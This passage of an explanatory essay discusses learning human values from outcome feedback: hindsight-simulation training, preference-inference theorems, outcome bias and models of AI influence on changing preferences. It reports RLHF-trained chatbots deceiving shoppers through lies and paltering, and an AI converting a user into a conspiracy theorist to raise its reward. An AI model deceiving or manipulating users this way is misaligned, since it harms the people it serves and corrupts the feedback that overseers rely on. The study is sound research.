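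After training, the most damaging tactic was *paltering*, misleading someone with true statements. In a regression that controlled for other kinds of misleading language, it lowered customers' utility by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. Paltering is also harder to correct with partial hindsight than outright lying, because every statement the customer can check is accurate.

### Two hundred real people

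Liang and colleagues tested whether the results carried over to people by recruiting 200 Americans online and assigning each to one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on immediate feedback, and ten used a version trained on partial hindsight. The researchers told participants which feature the item had to have. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, and received responses the chatbot had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share of participants who regretted their decision.

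| Training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a company that asked customers only at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Those ratings correlated significantly with how well people did when they used the hindsight version, but not when they used the RLHF version.

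The difference in utility is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁸ suggests. A t-test gives that value if it treats the 100 people in each group as independent. But the ten people who used the same chatbot in the same scenario drew on the same prepared responses, so one bad lie could mislead all of them. Liang and colleagues found false statements in eight of the ten scenarios for the RLHF version and in none for the hindsight version. This difference is probably real, and the hindsight version did better in most scenarios, but the comparison is based on only ten sets of responses.

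The participants also had little at stake. They earned $1.10 for about five minutes and didn't have to live with the television. Their hindsight ratings are useful evidence of how people react to learning that a chatbot misled them, but they don't show how people feel after a month with the wrong purchase.

A separate study checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a realistic customer. For each of ten scenarios, 30 people compared the two stores, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. The agreement on all ten scenarios is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten about one time in eighteen.

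### Tests outside the shop

Liang and colleagues then gave the trained versions of Llama-3-8B standard tests of truthfulness and privacy. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which asks a model to recognise invented content, the original model scored 57%, the RLHF version 50% and the hindsight version 58%. On a group of similar tests from the TrustLLM benchmark, the original model averaged 44%, the RLHF version 43% and the hindsight version 50%. The hindsight version also refused 71% of requests for private email addresses, compared with 62% for the original model and 58% for the RLHF version.

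Most of these differences are only a few percentage points, and the results are reported without error ranges. They suggest that learning to mislead shoppers made the model slightly less trustworthy elsewhere and that hindsight training avoided this, but they are weaker evidence that hindsight training improves honesty in general. It isn't obvious why learning to sell televisions truthfully would make a model more careful with email addresses, and the researchers don't isolate a cause.

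### Forecasting error or missing information?

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF can produce deception when evaluators see only part of what happened. For example, an evaluator who can't see an error may reward a system for hiding it. Liang and colleagues say their problem is different because their evaluators fail by mispredicting the future. As evidence, they point out that oracle hindsight does little better than partial hindsight, so more information doesn't seem to be what matters.

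This argument is not very convincing. Partial hindsight already reveals the most important hidden fact, whether the item has the required feature, so oracle hindsight could add little. The customer's mistake was also mostly about a fact that was already settled when she talked to the chatbot, whether the television had 8K, and the chatbot's prompt usually contained the answer. An evaluator with the same product list could probably have caught most of the lies without simulating anything.

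Simulation helps more when nobody can look up the answer. One example in the first version of the paper is a request for code that fits a curve to data. An evaluator may prefer the program whose curve passes through every point, even though it will predict new data badly. Running both programs on new data shows which is better, even to an evaluator who doesn't understand statistics. The traveller's exhaustion is similar, because no list of flight features includes it.

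### The requirement never changes

True utility depends on the customer's initial requirement. Suppose the cheap flight to the wedding costs $260, the direct one costs $400, and the traveller requires only the cheapest seat that gets her there before the ceremony. By this formula, the cheap flight scores 260/260 = 1 and the direct flight scores 260/400 = 0.65. The cheap flight still scores higher after she has slept through the dinner, because her request didn't include the dinner.

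The experiments can therefore show that hindsight corrects a mistaken forecast, such as the belief that a television has 8K. They can't test whether it also corrects a mistaken view of what is worth wanting, which is the half of the problem Dewey cared about most. A participant whom the researchers told to want 8K has no chance to discover that she can't tell it from 4K. This design was reasonable for a first experiment, since the researchers needed a right answer to measure against.

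The method itself doesn't require a fixed standard. A simulator could describe the missed dinner, and the model playing the traveller could mark the booking down. But then her new view of what matters would be a language model's guess about how she would feel. It would be another value hypothesis, which an assistant could use to decide what to mention before she books, but not an outcome that tests one. (Letting a system decide what its user will come to want raises further problems, which belong with the question of who should judge the outcome.)

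Liang and colleagues suggest building models of individual users into the simulation, since people value the same outcome differently. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to improve such models by comparing them with real behaviour. A language model writes a description of a user from a real conversation, and several simulators use it to play her. Judges compare what the simulated users did with what she really did, and the model revises its description accordingly. This could make a simulated traveller sound more like the real one, but it wouldn't by itself reveal how she would feel about the dinner unless the conversation was about something similar.

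Copying someone's behaviour is also easier than identifying the reason for it. *TellOnce* (2026) tested simulated users on 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with coding agents. When a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about 67% of the time. These preferences were probably relatively easy to identify, because they were about code and the researchers had just said what was wrong.

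### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This is good evidence that the simulator doesn't have to be much more capable than the model it trains. It is weaker evidence about large simulator errors, because whether a television has a listed feature is an easy question. The first version of the paper also describes the outcome as "ground truth information" that the system provides, which makes the task easier than predicting how a stranger's month will go.

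One likely source of error is how the model plays the simulated person. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to play students with a particular misconception. When the models received feedback, they tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem afresh, even if the feedback concerned a different mistake. Models that were better at solving problems were worse at playing these students. The shop avoids this problem because the simulated customer can't know the hidden features. But if an assistant told a simulated patient that antibiotics cure colds, the model playing the patient might draw on its medical knowledge and ignore the advice. The simulated outcome would then be fine, so training wouldn't penalize advice that could mislead a real patient.

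Errors can also grow during training, as the system learns which responses the simulator overrates. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows this in a different field, where it trains a model to propose AI experiments and rewards it according to a second model's predictions of their results. When the second model stayed fixed, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply after 64 training steps and reached about 2.0 by step 96. When the second model was periodically updated with the results of real experiments, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 at step 128.

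This is easier in software, because developers can run a command and check whether the simulator predicted the result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to predict how environments such as computer terminals and search engines will respond to an agent. When real consequences are this easy to observe, developers can also train an agent on them directly. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a teacher model re-evaluates an agent's action using the action's result. Training then moves the agent's own probabilities toward the teacher's, so that it acts more as if it had the result in advance, without needing that information when people use it.

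Long chains of consequences are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture processes with many stages, and they propose simulations that adapt as events unfold. Suppose someone asks whether to leave her job, and the simulator gets each step of what follows right 95% of the time. The chance that it gets all of the first 20 steps right is about 36%. Some of its mistakes won't matter, but an early mistake about whether she finds new work within three months could change everything after it.

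Simulation therefore reduces but does not remove the need for real delayed feedback, such as surveys after a trip. The experiment-proposing system used 236 real runs for its last update, so a developer that chose carefully whom to survey might need far fewer responses than the 11,000 comparisons that each shopping chatbot required. The most useful travellers to survey would be those who followed advice that the simulator rated highly, because a chatbot that had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would do the most harm through that advice.

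## Working out what a bad outcome shows

A follow-up survey can record that someone regrets a choice without recording why. She may have wanted something that wasn't worth wanting, or wanted something sensible and picked the wrong way to get it. She may also have been unlucky, or have reported a regret she doesn't feel. An assistant that blames the wrong cause will probably make a new mistake the next time she asks for help.

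### The standing desk

A man asks an assistant to order him a standing desk, and the assistant has three hypotheses about why. He may like standing while he works, he may want relief from back pain and think the desk will bring it, or he may just be repeating what a colleague said. Months later his back still hurts, and he regrets buying the desk. The assistant applies Bayes' rule, using its estimate of how likely he was to regret the purchase under each hypothesis:

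| Why he wanted the desk | Prior | Probability of regret | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He likes standing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| He wants relief and thinks the desk will bring it | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| He is repeating a colleague | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the priors by the probabilities of regret gives 0.05, 0.32 and 0.05, and dividing each by their total of 0.42 gives the posteriors.

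His regret makes the assistant more confident that he wants relief from back pain, because people who buy a standing desk for their backs are most likely to be disappointed when their backs still hurt. His mistake was believing that the desk would help. The assistant should therefore keep the aim of relief, drop the desk, and perhaps suggest a physiotherapist. If it had recorded only that he wanted a standing desk, it could have lowered its estimate of how much he wanted one, but it would have had no reason to think about his back.

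People want many things for the sake of something else, according to de Font-Reaulx (2025) in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. A method that gives each outcome a single number can record that she values being vaccinated, but not why. If she caught the flu anyway, the assistant would need that reason to know what to revise.

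Now suppose the desk arrived broken. The probability that the man regrets buying it might then be 0.9 under all three hypotheses about his reason. Because the 0.9 is the same for each, it cancels out and the posteriors equal the priors. He is as unhappy as in the previous case, but the assistant has learned only about the desk or the delivery company.

His report could also be wrong. Suppose he reports regret for 90% of the purchases he regrets and 20% of those he doesn't, perhaps because he hopes for a refund. The probability that he wants relief then rises to only 62%, instead of 76%.

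The three hypotheses don't include the possibility that he was wrong to want relief, so the assistant can't detect that mistake with this calculation. To do so, it would have to add that hypothesis and find out what happened to his back. If the pain had gone but he still regretted the desk, say because it took over the room where his children used to play, then his forecast about his back would have been right and he would be changing his mind about how much relief was worth.

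The result also depends on numbers the assistant had to assume. If people who like standing regretted their desks 40% of the time instead of 10%, the posterior for relief would be 56%. One might hope the assistant could learn these numbers by watching the man for long enough.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

It can't do this from his behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person using two components. The reward function R is what he wants, and the *planner* p turns what he wants into actions, including all his biases and mistakes. Together they produce his *policy* π, which is what he would do in every possible situation:

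p(R) = π

They then assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

Several strange accounts therefore fit the man with the desk perfectly. He might want nothing and act entirely out of habit. He might want to do exactly what he does at every moment, including wincing and complaining about the desk. Or he might want his back to hurt but always choose whatever serves his aims worst, so he looks for relief.

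The usual way to rule out strange theories is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Anyone who has both can calculate π, so no such program can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Programs for the strange accounts are only a few lines longer. For example, "he wants whatever he does" consists of π plus a rule that awards a point for each action π recommends. Turning a sensible account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function. Preferring simple theories therefore can't distinguish a man who wants relief and pursues it sensibly from one who wants pain and always acts against his aims.

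Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible accounts are longer than the strange ones, because they have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their case depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is very short. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, finds the proof suggestive but says it is specific to this measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods that machine learning uses to favour simple models.

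*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, the choice between two theories makes no practical difference if they always make the same predictions. With preferences, the choice can matter a great deal, because an assistant that thinks the man wants relief and one that thinks he wants pain would predict the same behaviour from him but do opposite things on his behalf.

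The appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives a more ordinary example of the problem, from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. An observer can't tell which from the call. Seeing her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but the observer would still have to assume that she isn't making a mistake.

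One reader of Armstrong's post objected that ordinary behaviour quickly rules out the strange accounts. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to refute the idea that he always acts against his own aims. Armstrong replied that any particular account is easy to rule out, but a huge number of others remain. The example also refutes the idea only if one already assumes that people don't want to be stabbed. That is a very safe assumption, but the reader didn't get it from observing his own behaviour. He was more convincing when he said that the theorem doesn't make inference hopeless, and Armstrong agreed that he wanted to make inference work, not abandon it.

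### Which assumptions help

Choosing between accounts that fit the behaviour equally well requires assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The standard choice model includes one, that people's mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because many biases are systematic.

A weaker option is to start with cases where somebody already knows what the person wants. A tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when researchers can treat the reward as known, they can estimate the server's beliefs from how he serves, provided they also restrict what those beliefs can look like. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses known rewards to learn how people turn what they want into behaviour,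 so that a system can interpret their behaviour when their aims are unknown. This approach seems promising for tennis and back pain, but it is harder to apply where people disagree about what anyone is trying to achieve.

A system could also assume that people learn from their own outcomes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before deciding that he likes thrillers best. If the system assumes only that his average loss from bad choices eventually shrinks to zero, it can work out which option is best for him by copying his latest choice. But it can't reliably work out how much better that option is. For example, a traveller who tries every option and ends up always flying direct might value a direct flight at $10 more than the alternatives, or at $1,000 more.

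Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the system can learn more if the person keeps choosing imperfectly in the way the standard model describes and β is known. The system can then infer how strongly the person prefers an option from how often they choose it. If β is 1 and the traveller settles into flying direct 88% of the time, she prefers it by about 2 units.

The theorem also applies to reports of regret, because what the man tells the assistant is part of his behaviour, so π already includes it. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone and says he is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are sincere, he prefers the sword. Without that assumption, he may just like saying "happy" when he is holding a sword. The assumption doesn't show that he is rational, since he might have wanted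 to lie about the sword and failed.

It helps if he can also influence which gift he receives. If he repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says he is glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that he wants it and acts sensibly. Simplicity becomes useful here because the assumption about regret has ruled out many of the alternatives. But people aren't always sincere about presents. If the iPhone came from a much-loved but formal relative, he might say he was delighted with it even if he wasn't. The assistant then needs complicated rules about when to believe him. As a reader of *Normative assumptions* points out, some people might also regret every choice they make. Their regret is equally likely under every hypothesis, so it is no more informative than it was for the broken desk.

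So outcome reports help an assistant get around the theorem only if it assumes that they are mostly sincere. The column of regret probabilities in the desk example implicitly depends on this assumption. The assumption would be reasonable for a desk, since few people have a reason to lie about one, but much less reasonable when the user wants to please someone or win an argument.

### People who don't notice failure

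A sincere report can be wrong if the person didn't notice what happened. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models someone who repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how often each one works. Suppose a pain cream helps half the time. Its user notices every success but remembers 40% of the failures as successes, so to him it seems to work 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. He therefore buys it exactly as an unbiased person would buy a cream that worked 70% of the time. An observer that sees only the purchases can never tell these two people apart, so its probability that the user is biased never changes.

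An observer who also knew how often the cream worked could judge much better what a bad outcome shows. An assistant therefore has good reason to collect facts about outcomes as well as people's reactions to them.

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which people discount failures more heavily the more confident they are. They prove that such a person can get stuck with an inferior option forever. An observer can test for this bias by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person will give up on it, while a sufficiently confident biased person will probably keep choosing it. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on confidence. For example, someone who always recognises a failure but overlooks some successes will give up just as an unbiased person would. The test also involves deliberately giving people bad results, which would be hard to justify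 with a pain cream.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People who do notice a bad result often blame the decision for what was only bad luck. Baron and Hershey (1988) measured this *outcome bias* in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70.

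The students knew the risks, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the decision from the result. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven had still shown the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people instead of 20 students and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

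Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments used gambles, which gave participants less reason to suspect that the decision maker knew something more. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the option he rejected also affected their ratings. If he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 on average when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, although he received $200 both times.

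In the last experiment, 111 students imagined another student drawing cards for them both, with each of them getting $20 if the card was red. The other student could draw from an ordinary deck or a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the student drew a losing card from the mystery deck and sensibly switched to the ordinary one, but lost again. Of the 29 people who read this version, 12 became less willing to let the student choose for them and only three became more willing. When the student won with the mystery deck and then switched away from it, which makes less sense, 13 became more willing and one became less willing.

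The effect isn't always large. In an experiment on predicting a physician's future competence, good outcomes added only 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are often legitimate evidence of what a decision maker probably knew, and that they can improve estimates of what will happen in similar cases. But they argue that an outcome by itself isn't evidence of what the decision maker values. The bypass patient's death doesn't show how much he wanted to live. Similarly, the assistant learned about the man's aims from his regret, not from the state of his back.

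Suppose an AI assistant recommends a $400 standing desk to a man with back pain, and he buys it but it doesn't help. Good studies show that standing desks relieve back pain for 40% of buyers, and relief would be worth $2,000 to him. On average he could expect to gain 0.4 × $2,000 − $400 = $400, so he was right to try it. The assistant should stop recommending the desk to him, but his result hardly changes what it should tell the next person with back pain.

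Outcome bias is a problem for training on hindsight feedback because evaluators will mark down some good advice that turned out badly. Suppose one piece of advice works 80% of the time and another works 60% of the time, and evaluators always prefer whichever worked. When only one works, they will prefer the worse advice about 27% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons the better advice still comes out ahead, so a developer can probably tolerate these errors. They are much more serious for an assistant trying to learn one man's values from one desk.

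*Hindsight bias* makes it harder to find out what someone had expected. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people who knew how a story ended to estimate how likely that ending would have seemed to people who didn't know. Their estimates were too high. This differs from outcome bias, which appears even when everyone knows the probabilities. The man might now say that he always doubted the desk would help. If the assistant believes him, it will conclude that he can't have bought the desk for relief, and will lower the probability of the only hypothesis it should consider more likely.

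Baron and Hershey suggest going back over a bad decision from the point of view of the person who made it. An assistant can do this more easily if it asks something like "How likely do you think this is to help your back?" before placing the order. If the man said 90%, he was probably overconfident. If he said 40%, he knew the odds and was unlucky.

### Risk attitudes that look like values

Even an accurate forecast doesn't fully explain a choice, because people don't simply multiply how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. They tend to give too much weight to rare disasters, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, examine what happens when a system that ignores this tries to learn someone's values. They use *cumulative prospect theory*, which replaces a probability p with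 a weight such as:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ at 0.69, a value close to estimates from experiments, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.7%.

Suppose missing her sister's wedding would be worth −100 units to the traveller, and a tight connection carries a 1% risk of it. She treats that risk as being as bad as a certain loss of 5.7 units. A system built on the assumption that she weights probabilities correctly will divide 5.7 by 1% and estimate the value of missing the wedding at −570. If a storm later raises the risk to 50%, she will treat it as being as bad as a certain loss of about 46, but the system will predict 285 and could spend far too much of her money to avoid the risk.

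Tung and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. When the simulated users followed prospect theory, a system that modelled their attitudes to risk learned rewards that led to much better choices than a system that didn't. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler system did better. In each case, the better system was the one that assumed the same theory its users followed. The results show that a mismatch between system and users matters, but because no real people took part, they don't show which theory describes people.

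It is harder to tell whether the traveller's dread of a 1% risk is a mistake or part of what she values. An assistant should correct for the dread if it is a mistake, but leave her preference alone if she would rather pay than spend a week worrying. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Prospect theory describes how people weight risks, but not which of those weights an assistant should respect.

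*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each answer, so that a probably biased judgment counts as weaker evidence. It criticises methods that lower β for every answer to a question that tends to provoke bias, because they also discount the people who avoided the mistake. Adjusting β for each answer is a sensible refinement, but somebody still has to decide which answers are biased.

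### Regret about a better alternative

People may also regret a good result because they could have had a better one. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people often compare two decisions by how far each fell short of the best available option, rather than by how good its result was.

Suppose a traveller took one trip worth 4 units to her when nothing better was available, and another worth 6 when she could have had 9. If she judges the trips by their results, the second is better by 2 units, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will prefer it 88% of the time. If she judges them by regret, meaning how far each fell short of the best available, the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 3, so the formula predicts that she will prefer the first 95% of the time. A system that assumes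 she is judging by results will then learn from her preference that a trip worth 4 is better than one worth 6.

The desk could cause the same confusion. If it eased the man's pain a little and he then learned that his insurance would have paid for physiotherapy, he might regret the desk as much as if it had done nothing. Baron and Hershey's participants similarly rated the choice of a certain $200 lower because the rejected gamble would have won. An assistant should therefore ask what he is comparing the desk with before concluding that it failed.

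Kim and colleagues turned their idea into a training method called RePO. It adds a term to DPO that measures how far the rest of a response departs from what the best policy would have done. They trained two small language models with it and compared them with models trained by other methods. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges the responses, the larger RePO model won 60.1% of its comparisons, compared with 44.5% for the DPO model and 63.9% for KTO, a method based on prospect theory. RePO did better than KTO on some other tests. The human-preference experiments used a synthetic dataset, and in the mathematics experiments the preferred answers were the correct ones. The results are good evidence that RePO is a useful training method, but only weak evidence that people's preferences follow regret.

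### The smoker with false beliefs

Once an assistant has identified a false belief, it has to decide what to do about the desire that depends on it. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants to smoke because he falsely believes that it has a negligible effect on his health, and who would not smoke otherwise. Should an AI system help him to smoke? De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open, but he gives a formula for how much someone values a thing, which shows where the belief comes in. In a simple version with one consequence and good health set at zero, it is:

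V(smoking) = r(smoking) + V(illness) × [P(illness if he smokes) − P(illness if he doesn't)]

Here r is how much he values smoking for its own sake. Suppose r is 3 and a serious illness is worth −50. If he thinks smoking adds 1 percentage point to his risk of that illness, smoking is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to him. If it really adds 15 points, it is worth 3 − 7.5 = −4.5. Both calculations use the same basic values and differ only in the forecast.

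If an assistant just orders the cigarettes, it helps him act on a mistake that harms his health, which he cares about more. But if it quietly refuses, it is relying on its own guess about what he would do if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx stipulates that this man would stop. A real assistant would have to infer that from evidence that also fits a man who knows the risks and enjoys smoking enough to accept them.

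The best response is probably to tell the smoker about the risk and then let him decide. De Font-Reaulx also discusses a simpler case, in which Ben picks up a can of anchovies that he may have mistaken for tuna. Nobody would think it paternalistic to tell Ben what is on the label. Telling the smoker about the risk also tests the hypothesis about him. If he stops, the assistant was right about what he wanted. If he carries on, he may not believe the warning, he may value smoking more than the assistant thought, or he may be addicted and wish he could stop. In the last case, his desires conflict even though he has the facts right, so better information won't settle which one to serve.

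The assistant also can't wait to see whether he comes to regret smoking, since the illness might take decades to appear. It has to rely on what happened to other smokers. Their illnesses are good evidence about his risk, but they don't show how much he enjoys a cigarette.

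## Who judges the outcome when preferences change

Testing a preference by its outcome requires a judgment about the outcome, and that judgment could be wrong too. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight missed a family dinner and now thinks such dinners are worth paying for. But her new view is also a preference. She might fly direct to every family event for ten years and then decide that she never much enjoyed them. That verdict would be another preference she could test, and so on without end, which philosophers call a regress.

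People's later judgments aren't always better than their earlier ones, so an assistant can't simply go by the latest. An assistant that talks to someone every day can influence what she wants, and her approval may then show only that the influence worked.

### Ways to stop the regress

Dewey answered that people test each preference against others they aren't questioning at the time, so the traveller can learn from her trip without a final standard. But those other preferences can drift too. Suppose a man spends a year getting involved in a conspiracy movement. He makes new friends and picks up new ideas about what counts as evidence, and each step looks sensible by the standards he has adopted so far.

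When a system may have changed someone's preferences, looking at more of the consequences provides more evidence about the outcome but no final standard for judging it. A man may say he loves his gambling app, but his savings, his sleep and his wife's opinion are evidence too. His wife's opinion is useful because the app probably hasn't influenced her. Still, his savings count against the app only if somebody decides that they matter more than the fun.

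Another test is whether a preference survives further reflection. In the strictest versions, the standard is what an ideal observer would want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, quote the philosopher Richard Brandt's description of such an observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". They doubt that anyone could put a real person in that state. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests a more practical test, taking a change of moral preference seriously if it came from deliberation and perhaps ignoring it otherwise. This would filter out moods and careless answers. But a preference can be stable without being right, and the man in the conspiracy movement may have deliberated for hundreds of hours.

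These checks are probably good enough for most everyday choices, because nobody is trying to change the traveller's mind about dinners. They are much weaker when the system being tested has also shaped the person's standards and the information she reflects on.

### A model of people who change

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a system in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model then has two main parts:

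- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how the person would evaluate the action if she were in cognitive state θ.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′.

The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. Different versions of her, including some that didn't exist when the system acted, can score the same action differently. Because θ includes her beliefs, the model doesn't by itself distinguish a corrected forecast from a change in values. Carroll and colleagues think that modelling beliefs separately is important, but that fully separating them from preferences would be very hard.

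In their simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The natural Bob gives inaction a score of 10 and the conspiracy theories −100. The converted Bob gives inaction −100 and the conspiracy theories 100. Over ten steps, starting with the natural Bob, the totals depend on who judges:

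| Who judges | The AI does nothing | The AI always shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 100 | 800 |

Letting the final Bob judge rewards the system for converting him, even if there is only one step. Letting each moment's Bob judge does so whenever there are at least three steps, because he objects only to the first. A stronger objection would only delay the problem. If the natural Bob scored the first step at −10,000, converting him would still be rewarded after 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two selves and a permanent change.

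Adding up a user's clicks, as some recommender systems do, is close to judging each outcome by the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to judging by a person's final preferences, since people evaluate a response after it may have influenced them. The same is true of hindsight feedback. This did no harm in the hindsight simulation experiments, because the researchers fixed what each customer wanted. With real users, asking later corrects bad forecasts but also gives a system more time to change the preferences they will judge by. The same tradeoff applies to long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight heavily after the GPT-4o update.

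Judging the outcome by Bob's initial preferences seems safer, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that something similar can happen to a whole society when systems are aligned too strongly with people's past preferences and fall further behind as norms change.

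A person's initial self can also ask for something that their later self will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one. If he does, he will dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step. An assistant that follows Derek's initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one.

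### When every self must agree

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The other five are:

| Objective | How it judges | What it does to the natural Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural shifts | By the selves he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | By each moment's self, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence too |
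| Myopic | By the current self, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Favours clickbait, which costs users' trust later |
| Privileged | By one self chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is their own proposal. For a policy π, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation, it requires:

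EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every cognitive state θ the person could reach

EU_θ is the total score this version of the person would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where any alternative that is better for some selves is worse for others. In Bob's case, the natural Bob vetoes any policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories, so only inaction is left.

ParetoUD does allow some influence. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Under ParetoUD, an AI may make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues aren't sure whether this is acceptable.

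Their best argument that no formula will settle the matter is a second story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Any rule that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change has to treat the two cases alike, so treating them differently requires a judgment about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

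The scores may be wrong, since a Bob who really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist would score it low enough to prevent it. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows every self's scores, which makes its task easier than any real assistant's. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. This seems fair, but AI assistants, unlike friends, can be trained on the approval of millions of people.

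### Models that learned to manipulate

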